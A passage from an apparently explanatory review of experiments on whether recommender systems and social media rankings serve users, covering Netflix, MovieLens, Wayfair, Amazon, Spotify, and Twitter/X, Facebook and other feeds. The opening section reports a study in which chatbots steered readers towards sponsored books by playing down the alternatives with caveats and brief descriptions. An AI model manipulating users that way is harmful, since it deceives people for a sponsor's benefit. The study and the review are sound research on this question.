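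Placement alone had little effect, and adding a conversation without persuasion made little difference. Persuasion more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book, and labels did not significantly reduce that share. Playing down the alternatives seemed to work better than praising the sponsored books. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the others or described them only briefly. This resembles the theoretical case in which a platform gets its suggestion accepted by making the user's other options worse, but here the chatbot made only their descriptions worse.

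Because Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the rest. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect people's choices, but not that the readers ended up with worse books.

To see how much readers valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. Even if so, that conviction is weak evidence that the chatbots served readers' interests. When readers learned which books were sponsored and could decide again, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion, so roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book gave it up. In the search group, the share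 fell by about 1 point, which could have been chance.

The offer also shows that readers had little at stake. About two-thirds preferred $1 to a book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. People may be easier to steer when they care so little about the outcome.

Readers who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page. But they were no more confident that the book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. A company that asked only about satisfaction would have concluded that the chatbot was the better recommender.

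### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore recommendations that would help them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of people who had seen the model do better than a human forecaster. Banker and Khetani cite similar findings about hiring, legal and medical decisions.

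People also sometimes resist bad advice. Banker and Khetani describe a 2004 experiment in which experts recommended an inferior product and people became 23% more likely to choose the better one. The opposite happened with the chargers. The results may differ because people resent bad advice when they know enough about the subject to recognise it, and otherwise defer to it.

The difficulty of a task also seems to affect how much people rely on algorithms. Eric Bogert and two colleagues asked 1,500 people to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph, and offered them a suggestion from either an algorithm or a large group of other people. According to the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, participants relied more on the algorithm as the crowds grew and counting became harder. Like Banker and Khetani's students, they relied on an algorithm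 more when they had less reason to trust themselves. Self-doubt can lead people to follow an algorithm whether or not its advice is good.

Following recommendations often helps people choose better. Schleef cites an experiment by Yiting Chen, Ziye Wu and Songfa Zhong in which people chose between pairs of lotteries with recommendations from the kinds of algorithm that real services use. They tended to follow the recommendations, and they made faster and better decisions than without them.

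If people make both kinds of mistake, how often they follow recommendations is a poor measure of how well they use them. For example, two groups of shoppers might each receive 100 suggestions, 80 good and 20 bad. The first group accepts 68 of the good ones and 2 of the bad ones. The second accepts 56 good and 14 bad. Both groups follow 70% of the suggestions, but the second makes seven times as many bad purchases and passes up twice as many good ones. Banker and Khetani therefore propose judging a recommender by a score that counts both kinds of mistake, rather than by how many people adopt its advice.

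### Small stakes and short acquaintance

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Nobody in the simulated headphone shop spent their own money, and Banker and Khetani put only two participants' headphone choices into effect. Schleef's subjects earned an average bonus of $5.73. People buying a laptop or choosing a pension might check a recommendation more carefully. But they might also understand the product less well than they understand a phone charger, which in Banker and Khetani's account would make them defer more.

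The systems were also new to everyone who used them. Participants may have assumed that researchers would give them honest advice, which they might not assume of a shop. Most made only one or two choices, so they had no chance to be disappointed and adjust. People can learn in at least some settings. Schleef cites work by Jessica Fong, Olivia Natan and Ranmit Pantle in which participants adapted to a change in the ranking algorithm without being told about it.

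Schleef's subjects had little idea how much the better algorithm was worth to them, even though they had 20 rounds and saw the exact odds of every lottery on each list. Shoppers on a real site would probably find this harder to judge, since they may never see the better products that a recommender left out.

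## Field experiments on shops, films and other catalogues

In a field experiment, people use a real service for their own purposes and have as much at stake as usual. Most already know the service. But the researchers no longer know which film or dress would be best for each person. They can measure quite precisely how recommendations change what people do, but they need a proxy for whether people benefit.

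Even the effect on behaviour is hard to measure without an experiment, because a good recommender suggests things that people might have chosen anyway. Netflix members who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than the average member would be without a recommendation. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* attributes 51% of this gap to the system's choice of audience, since these members were more likely to watch the title anyway, and the other 49% to the recommendation itself. Treating the whole gap as the effect of the recommendation would therefore overestimate that effect by a factor of about two.

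Researchers avoid this mistake by assigning recommendations at random. They can hide recommendations from a random half of users, give some users a different algorithm, or choose at random which items the system may recommend. Large random groups are alike on average in taste, income and everything else. If the groups later behave more differently than chance would explain, the recommendations caused the difference.

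### Hiding recommendations from shoppers

Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, worked with a mid-sized American retailer that sold about 35,000 products on its website. For nine weeks in 2015, half the visitors saw four similar products beside each product they opened, and the other half saw the same page without them. The data cover 430,349 visitors and 573,665 searches, each for one kind of product, such as women's skirts.

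Visitors who saw recommendations bought something in 6.1% of searches, compared with 6.0% for those who didn't, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Recommendations had a clearer effect on how people searched. Visitors who saw them opened more product pages and used the category menus and search bar less. But visitors without recommendations still found many of the same products. They opened an average of 0.21 pages per search for products the system would have suggested, compared with 0.36 among visitors who saw the suggestions.

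Buyers with recommendations also paid about 40 cents less, in a shop where the products people viewed cost $39 on average. The saving was larger in more expensive categories. Wan and colleagues' estimates imply that it was about 6 cents where the average price was $20 and 86 cents where it was $60. Price is the study's most convincing measure of benefit because it doesn't depend on guessing what shoppers like. But buyers with recommendations chose different products from buyers without them, and the cheaper products may also have been worse.

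Wan and colleagues used a score from the recommender itself to test whether the products suited buyers better. The system gives each pair of products an "affinity score" based on how often earlier visitors viewed or bought both. Viewing both in one session has the most weight, at 70, compared with 20 for viewing one and buying the other. Wan and colleagues reason that people view and buy what is valuable to them, so a product with a high affinity to the first one a visitor opened is probably valuable to her too. By this measure, visitors with recommendations viewed and bought products of higher value.

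The argument again relies on revealed preference, since it infers what a product is worth to one shopper from what other shoppers looked at. It also favours the recommender, which picks the four products with the highest affinity scores. Anyone who clicks on its suggestions will tend to raise the average score of the products she views, whether or not she likes them. Wan and colleagues got similar results when they recalculated the scores using only visitors who had seen no recommendations. That removes the recommender's influence on the scores, but the measure of success is still very close to what the recommender maximises. The simulated headphone shop had the same weakness, but its participants could say afterwards whether they would rather have had the other product.

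The retailer did not favour profitable products, so the experiment shows what fairly honest recommendations do for shoppers. It recorded purchases but not whether buyers were glad of them a month later, so it relies on the assumption that buyers endorse what they buy (condition 2). It also can't detect effects on the whole market. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, sellers raised their prices once consumers had a recommender. If that happened in a real shop, visitors without recommendations would pay the higher prices too, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the loss.

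### Giving Netflix a simpler algorithm

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix used simpler recommenders. It models about 2 million American members, based on what they watched over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a member's chance of choosing a title depends on how well it fits her viewing history, plus a bonus if it appears in a prominent place on her home screen. Netflix shows some titles partly at random to learn about them, so the researchers could estimate the bonus separately from the member's taste. They then simulated three simpler recommenders. Engagement in the table is the chance that a member plays anything on a given day, and concentration is a standard index that rises when a few titles account for more of the viewing.

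| Simulated recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a personalised method of the kind Netflix used in 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

These figures come from simulations, but the researchers checked the model against a randomised experiment. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million members each saw more of one category of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The model predicted fairly well which titles would gain or lose viewers, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual shifts. Replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change than any of these groups experienced, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the model's predictions about that.

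Netflix's best-known figure is that recommendations influence about 80% of the hours members stream. Yet in the simulation, members given random recommendations would still play something on 84% as many days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts hours and the other counts days. Members in the simulation could also still search and resume programmes they had already started. Even so, the figures suggest that much of the viewing that comes through recommendations would happen without good ones, which makes people's reliance on a recommender a poor guide to how much difference it makes to them.

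The 16% could be too low or too high. The researchers think the true loss would be larger, because members would stop trusting a home screen full of random titles. But if years of recommendations have made members worse at choosing for themselves, as in Rafieian and Zuo's simulation, the figure overstates how much more they watch than they would have if they had never had a recommender.

Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor. In their model, members choose as if a recommendation added a bonus to a title's value. Recommending a title even to an average member, who may have no particular taste for it, roughly triples the chance that she watches it. The researchers make no precise claim about members' welfare, because the bonus could reflect either useful information or mere prominence. Suppose an evening away from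 Netflix is worth 5 to a member, and she would choose as if a certain film were worth 4, or 6 if it is on her home screen. The recommendation leads her to watch it. If it gave her accurate information that the film would suit her, the film may really be worth 6, and she gains 1. If it only caught her eye, the film is still worth 4, and she loses 1. Netflix records the same play in both cases.

### When recommendations improve

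Netflix has also measured how better recommendations affect reliance. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every change Netflix's engineers released during the experiment. All six researchers worked at Netflix.

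| Outcome per subscriber | Change due to the newer recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Share of sessions in which the first play came from a recommendation | +0.5% |
| Titles watched for 30 minutes (or to the end, if shorter) on the first day | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs up | +0.57% |

The changes are small. For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is less than half a minute. But they came from only two months' work, and the rise in days with a play is about a twentieth of what *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* attributes to a decade of progress.

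This is some of the best evidence that reliance goes with benefit. When the recommendations improved, people used them more and found more titles that they stayed with and liked. A thumbs up is better evidence than a play that a member endorses her choice, because she gives it after watching. The newer recommender also shifted suggestions from the most-watched 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, although no engineer had designed it to. Members could have searched for the hits or closed the app if they had found the replacements unappealing, but they watched more.

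But the average title they played was no better. The share of titles that earned a thumbs up fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for 30 minutes, while the shares that reached 15 and 45 minutes did not change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations raise the average by leading some people from a popular title to one that suits them better. They also lower it by persuading others to play something when they would otherwise have played nothing, because those extra titles tend to be weaker matches. When the researchers tried to exclude the extra titles, they could not tell whether the remaining ones had become better or worse.

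Netflix can't see what the extra viewing replaced, so it can't tell whether the viewing benefited anyone. A member who liked a film may have liked it less than the book she would otherwise have read. Thumbs and viewing time are also not fully independent checks on the recommender, because Netflix trains it partly on those signals, and some of the changes in the experiment altered the weight given to each signal. Both groups had used Netflix's recommendations before the experiment began, so any effect the system had already had on their tastes would be present in both. The comparison therefore relies on condition 3 and cannot test it.

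### Information or prominence

MovieLens is better suited to separating the two parts of Netflix's bonus. It is a non-commercial site that predicts how users will rate films but doesn't stream them, so it has no reason to steer anyone. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that ran there for about six months in 2021, with 1,006 users in the main analysis.

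For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predictions. The films ranked 10th, 11th and 12th for a user, for example, formed one group. Within each group, they randomly chose one film that the site could recommend, one that it could show only in a survey, and one that it would neither recommend nor include in the survey. The survey showed a film's title and poster, but not its predicted rating, and asked how much the user expected to like it and how sure she was. A recommended film appeared with its predicted rating among eight "top picks" on her home page, and could also appear in the survey.

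Since people watch the films outside the site, the researchers had to estimate who had watched what. They used either the date a user rated a film or a stricter measure that also drew on the user's survey answers. The table covers groups in which the site had shown the user at least one of the three films.

| What the site could do with the film | Watched, by date of rating | Watched, by the stricter measure |
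|---|---|---|
| Neither show it in a survey nor recommend it | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Show it in a survey only | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Recommend it | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Drawing attention to a film in a survey made people somewhat more likely to watch it, and recommending it added more. By the stricter measure, the recommendation added nine times as much as the survey did. Recommendations also led people to look for more information, raising the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%, while the survey alone had no effect. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work largely by giving people information.

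That conclusion is plausible, but the two treatments differed in more than information. A poster in a survey is probably less noticeable than a place at the top of the home page, and users could not click on it to learn more. Some of the effect the researchers attribute to information may therefore come from greater prominence. The surveys offer a more direct test, because users gave their expectations both before and after a recommendation. On average, recommendations did not make them more certain about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. They did both for users who had been unsure, but only slightly. The estimates imply that even the least certain users became about 0.02 more certain, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they would have been otherwise. This probably understates the effect, because people whose minds changed most would often have watched the film,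 after which the researchers could no longer ask what they expected of it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, again finds that information matters more than attention, particularly for less experienced consumers.

If this is right, it gives some support to inferring benefit from reliance, since someone who follows a recommendation because she has learnt something is more likely to gain than someone who follows it because it was in front of her. The experiment also offers evidence on condition 1, which requires accurate beliefs. On average, users' expectations of unseen films matched the ratings they gave after watching. However, these users were experienced, each having rated more than 100 films, and overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. The predicted ratings displayed on the site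 may also have influenced the ratings users gave, as displayed predictions did in Adomavicius and colleagues' laboratory experiments.

The main outcome was still whether people watched a film, which doesn't measure how much better the film was for them than what they would otherwise have watched.

### Turning purchases into dollars

Economists can estimate a benefit by fitting a model of demand to people's choices and calculating consumer surplus from it. Suppose a furniture shop lists a $40 lamp first and a $55 lamp further down. The $55 lamp is worth $25 more to one shopper, but she would pay $12 to avoid the effort of finding it. She buys the $40 lamp, because finding and buying the other would leave her $2 worse off (25 − 15 − 12 = −2). If a personalised ranking puts the $55 lamp first, she buys that one and her surplus rises by $10.

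In a real study, the researcher sees only prices and choices, and must use a model to infer the $25 and the $12 from how far shoppers look and what they buy. If many scroll past the cheap lamp to reach the expensive one, the model estimates that the expensive one is worth the extra money and effort. The surplus is therefore revealed preference expressed in dollars. A careful model accounts for people's tendency to buy what comes first. But it counts a purchase the buyer soon regretted the same as one she still values ten years later, so it assumes condition 2, and usually condition 1 as well.

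Robert Donnelly, Ayush Kanodia and Ilya Morozov studied the online furniture retailer Wayfair in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (2024). In a large randomised experiment, some shoppers saw products in a personalised order and others saw a single order based on bestsellers. Personalisation led people to look at more products and buy more. The researchers then estimated a model of how people search, and used it to calculate consumer surplus and work out what the personalised ranking was designed to achieve. They concluded that it gave some weight to the retailer's profit but still raised consumer surplus substantially.

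A retailer can therefore steer shoppers and still leave them better off than a bestseller list would. Similarly, the commercially focused ranking in the headphone experiment beat a random order. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may limit their own steering to keep customers, which fits the theoretical argument about reputation. Their comparison shows that the retailer's ranking beats an alternative, which is enough under condition 5. To find out whether the retailer ranks products on her behalf, a shopper would need to compare its ranking with one that gives no weight to profit.

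### Steering in live catalogues

Outsiders can sometimes detect steering without a company's help, but showing that it harmed users is harder. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay studied how Amazon treats its own brands, such as Amazon Basics. They recruited shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded the search results each shopper saw. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable characteristics. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products received.

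Shoppers who bought an Amazon cable because it came near the top may have paid more or got less than they could have. But Amazon's brands could also be better in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as reliability, in which case a recommender that served users best might rank them highly too. The study shows that Amazon's products had an advantage in the ranking but doesn't estimate whether or how much it harmed shoppers. To measure that, a researcher could remove the advantage for a random group of shoppers, then compare what they and the other shoppers paid, what they returned and how they rated their purchases after using them.

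Playlists give a streaming service similar power. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated in 2018 that a place on Today's Top Hits, one of Spotify's most popular playlists, brought a song almost 20 million extra streams. Record companies therefore have much to gain from getting their songs on such playlists, and some people in the industry suspected that Spotify favoured the major labels.

Aguiar, Waldfogel and Sarah Waldfogel tested this suspicion in *Playlisting Favorites* (2021), using the order in which Spotify's editors ranked songs on its New Music Friday playlists in 2017. If the editors had been biased towards the major labels, songs from independent labels should later have been streamed more than major-label songs with the same rank. They were streamed less, which suggests that the editors favoured independent music. People compiled these playlists, so the result may not apply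 to Spotify's algorithms. The test also uses later streams to measure how well a song served listeners. By that measure, more major-label songs would have served them slightly better, but stream counts might understate how much a listener values discovering a small band she still loves.

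## Field experiments on social media feeds

A Netflix member picks a title before she watches it, but someone scrolling through a social feed has often read a post before she can decide whether to. Time spent on a feed is therefore weaker evidence of people's preferences than the films they choose to play. Social feeds also differ in that other users write the posts, partly with the ranking in mind.

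A platform can switch off its ranking and show a reverse-chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers can then compare the two feeds and, if people use the ranked one more, check whether they also value it more.

### How Twitter's users rated the posts it chose

Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a reverse-chronological one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked whether people also preferred the posts the ranking chose. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. The extension covered the screen during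 collection, so participants first saw the posts in a survey that mixed the two sets in random order. They said what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random ranked post would score higher than a random chronological one 52% of the time with a difference of 0.06, and 60% of the time with a difference of 0.37.

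| Participants' answers | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| I want to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| This post makes me angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| The author is angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that the algorithm chose. But they liked its political choices less than the newest political posts from accounts they followed. The political posts it chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and reading them left people with a lower opinion of their political opponents.

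Milli and colleagues expected ranked posts to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies keep the algorithms that bring users back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data did not support. Ranked posts made readers slightly happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Anger alone doesn't show that a post was bad for someone. A person following a war may want to read reports that anger her. But the participants also said they wanted fewer political posts like the ones the ranking chose, which makes it harder to argue that the anger served their interests. A defender of the ranking could reply that people don't like to admit, even in a survey, that they enjoy arguments.

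The researchers also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty posts that each participant had judged, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, these posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile, and they made readers happier.

However, this feed was more one-sided. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. If a user's considered preferences include being well informed, she may not endorse the whole feed built from her answers about single posts, though someone who cares only about her satisfaction might not object to it. When the researchers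 broke ties between equally wanted posts in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided than Twitter's own feeds.

This simulation could not show whether people would enjoy such a feed or keep using it. The pool of posts was also narrow, since the algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement. It may have included few civil posts from the other side.

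In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the audit's data and note that Milli and colleagues collected them about a month before Twitter first published its code. Elon Musk had recently bought the company. In a politically balanced group of 376 participants, his account appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 people but in the chronological feeds of only 94. X has since begun paying some creators and has changed how it scores posts. The audit is therefore evidence about ranking by predicted engagement, and its figures may not hold for X today.

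### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

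Neither feed was clearly better for users on this evidence. The ranked feed kept people's attention for longer and showed them less from unreliable sources, but it also showed them more incivility. The comparison of sources is itself uncertain. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the experiment, the ranked feed therefore contained less misinformation than it otherwise would have.

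The experiment on X that found a shift in political opinions also measured use and well-being. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, report that 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The ranked feed is the default on X, so these people had chosen to avoid it. The researchers paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. An index of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among those who moved.

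People therefore used X more with a feed they had previously turned down. They might have misjudged it and liked it more than they expected, or they might have found it harder to stop using, as the impulsive self does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Either way, the preference revealed by their choice of setting conflicts with the one revealed by their use of the app.

Moving these users to the ranked feed had no significant effect on their well-being. The estimate is compatible with anything from a gain of about 0.04 standard deviations to a loss of about 0.10. This rules out a large benefit, but the questions were about life satisfaction, which one setting in one app could hardly change much. Users who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant change in well-being either. Their engagement did not fall significantly, so the ranking seems to have made little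 difference to how much they used X.

If ranking is judged by how much people use a platform, the strongest evidence for it comes from India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with "TipTop", her name for a video and image platform similar to TikTok. From February to December 2023, the platform replaced the usual personalised ranking for about 2 million randomly chosen users with posts drawn at random from all those in their language. Another 6 million users kept the personalised ranking. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know about this one, whereas most of the other experiments relied on volunteers.

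Kalra analysed about 232,000 active users of the Hindi version. In the first month, those shown random posts spent 35% less time on the platform (about 4.5 hours instead of 7). They viewed 14% fewer posts, which implies they spent about a quarter less time on each. They were also more likely to use search and to leave the platform altogether. Kalra concludes that users value personalisation because it saves them the effort of finding what they like.

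This is plausible, since people who search more after losing the ranking are probably looking for something they miss. But it is an inference from their behaviour. The experiment's registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (2023), includes Kalra's plan to ask users about their well-being and how much they would pay for personalisation. Either answer would measure value more directly than time spent does.

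Interest fell most among users who had previously seen the most "toxic" posts, meaning posts rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. These users viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds and reported spending more time on other platforms. Users who had seen the fewest toxic posts did not view fewer posts, even though random selection changed their feeds considerably and exposed them to more toxicity. Personalisation therefore increased use most among people with a taste for hostile material. Whether satisfying that taste serves their interests depends on whether they endorse it. Satisfying it may also harm the Muslim minority that many of the political posts attacked.

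### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) removed only the toxic material from people's feeds. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded what people saw for two weeks, then began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them without telling them. It hid the 7% of posts, comments and replies that a classifier predicted more than three in ten readers would call toxic.

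Over the next six weeks, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. By the usual revealed-preference argument, the researchers had made the feeds worse, since people used them less and other sites more.

The researchers reject this argument. Someone may dislike an insulting post but be unable to resist reading the replies, in which case more insults would raise her engagement and make her worse off. To test this, they ran a second experiment in which 4,120 people saw different mixtures of toxic and milder posts. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase. Opening the comments took time and earned participants no extra money.

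The researchers then measured how much participants would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. The more unpleasant people find the posts, the more they should ask for. Some evidence, though not conclusive, suggested that participants wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing made no significant difference to the amount they asked for. Participants found the hateful post less entertaining than its milder counterpart, but found the post with swearing more entertaining than its counterpart.

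Toxicity can attract clicks whether or not people enjoy it. A company that hid all of it might spare its users some abuse but also deprive them of jokes they liked. The evidence that hateful posts raise engagement while lowering welfare is suggestive, and it comes from people judging a few posts in a survey. It would be stronger if the people whose feeds the extension filtered had also said how much money those feeds were worth to them.

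### Other ways to rank a feed

Two recent trials measured both people's use of social media and their experience of it under rankings that researchers designed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger trial, which lasted six months around the 2024 American election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five new rankings, which a browser extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers.

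Two of the rankings promoted posts and comments that a classifier judged to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with others that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties, and a fifth added news from reliable outlets with a range of political views.

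On average, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. An index of how people described their recent experiences on social media fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being. Most of the new rankings were designed mainly to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, which fell slightly.

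These results are fairly good for the companies' own rankings, at least on Facebook and Reddit, where people spent more time with the usual feed. Participants with the usual feeds also reported slightly better experiences. On X, the new rankings increased use, although people's reported experiences worsened overall. The index of experiences isn't specific to X, so it doesn't prove that people liked X less while using it more. But the increase does show that X's own ranking didn't maximize the time people spent there, so we can't assume that changing a commercial ranking always reduces engagement.

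Most of the decline in reported experience came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray, Baker and colleagues suggest that people may have found bad news upsetting and challenges to their views unpleasant. These rankings may also have displaced posts that people found meaningful from accounts they had chosen to follow. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly worsen people's experience, and it reduced partisan hostility by 0.042 standard deviations.

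The five rankings were mostly designed to make people dislike their political opponents less, and none was an attempt to build the best recommender for users. A user could accept that aim and still prefer her old feed because the new one was duller. The trial therefore shows that Facebook and Reddit beat some alternatives with other goals, but it doesn't show how close they came to what was best for their users.

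The other trial took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. According to Northwestern University (2026), William Brady and colleagues compared a feed they ranked by engagement with a reverse-chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* explains that the third feed reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify too much, many of them politically extreme, without removing controversial posts or balancing political views. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,000 users to the three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

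The engagement feed amplified toxic and moralised political content, and the alternatives reduced this without worsening people's overall experience. Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* goes further and says the redesign made social media more enjoyable. Even the weaker claim counts against engagement ranking, because ranking posts by what people respond to should at least give them a better experience than listing posts by date. Brady told MediaCat's *Study* that the experiment did not show users getting bored and leaving, and that the supposed trade-off between engagement and less divisive content "may be overstated". But people who have joined a study may put up with a dull feed longer than other users would. The researchers also used their own engagement feed, and a large company's system might satisfy users better because it has far more data about them.

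### What the comparisons leave out

A reverse-chronological feed is a weak baseline. Suppose a woman follows her sister, who posts once a week, and a newspaper that posts 100 times a day. In a chronological feed, she gets 700 posts from the newspaper for each one from her sister. Almost any ranking that took into account that she always reads her sister's posts would do better. Twitter's lead of 0.06 standard deviations over such a weak baseline is therefore unimpressive. Random posts, as on TipTop, are an even weaker baseline. A ranking that outperforms either one may still fall far short of the user-best recommender.

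The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people in the X experiment kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. At the end of the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues collected the chronological feeds of a small group of users. Among those who had started on the chronological setting, users moved to the ranked feed had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than users who had stayed. Comparing the two feeds therefore misses any effect of the algorithm that is common to both.

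Long reliance on ranking may make the chronological feed look worse in another way. Someone whose feed has been ranked for years has had little reason to unfollow accounts that bore her, since the algorithm hides most of their posts. When a researcher switches the ranking off, those posts all come back. She would probably have unfollowed more of these accounts if she had used a chronological feed all along, so the experiment overstates how much ranking has helped her, as a similar experiment would for Rafieian and Zuo's dependent film viewers.

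These experiments change what some people see but hardly affect what anyone posts. Kalra changed the feeds of 1% of TipTop's users, too few to give creators a reason to make different videos. Milli and colleagues note that if a ranking rewards angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and these will appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds would then underestimate the harm. It could also underestimate the benefit if ranking encourages talented newcomers by helping them find an audience.

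The experiment on hiding toxic posts suggests that such effects could be large. When participants saw less toxicity, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything they had written. If a platform made the same change for everyone, each user would see the effects of other people's calmer feeds as well as her own. Her reasons for preferring the engagement-ranked feed may therefore depend on everyone around her using it, as in condition 4. Experiments that assign feeds to scattered individuals can't reveal this.

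Most of the trials were also short. Stray, Baker and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking, which is longer than the experiments on X, Bluesky or toxic posts lasted. TipTop's 35% fall in use was measured in the first month, so some of it may be a reaction to a sudden and unexplained change. The six-month trial gave participants time to adjust, but they still had their usual feeds on their phones, which probably made its effects smaller.

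Platforms could run longer and larger comparisons. Efstratiou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Twitter assigned about 2 million users to a chronological feed and worked with academics to measure how much its ranking amplified politicians and news sources. If Twitter had asked those users and a matching group with ranked feeds which posts they were glad to have seen, the answers would have shown whether people also valued the feed they used more.

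## Experiments that take a service away or put a price on it

The experiments on feeds more often measured how long people stayed than how much they valued the feed. Economists can estimate that value by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a few weeks, or by paying people to give it up and seeing how their lives change. Both methods measure the value of the whole service, including friends, messages and everything people post, so they provide only indirect evidence about its recommendations. They test more directly whether heavy use of a service shows that people benefit from it.

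### Asking for a price

A shopper who pays $55 for a lamp shows that she values it at $55 or more, but people pay nothing for Facebook, so their spending doesn't show how much they value it. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni therefore asked people online how much they would have to be paid to give up access to various digital services. They compared the answers with those from experiments that gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. They concluded that digital goods had created large gains in well-being that gross domestic product (GDP) does not measure.

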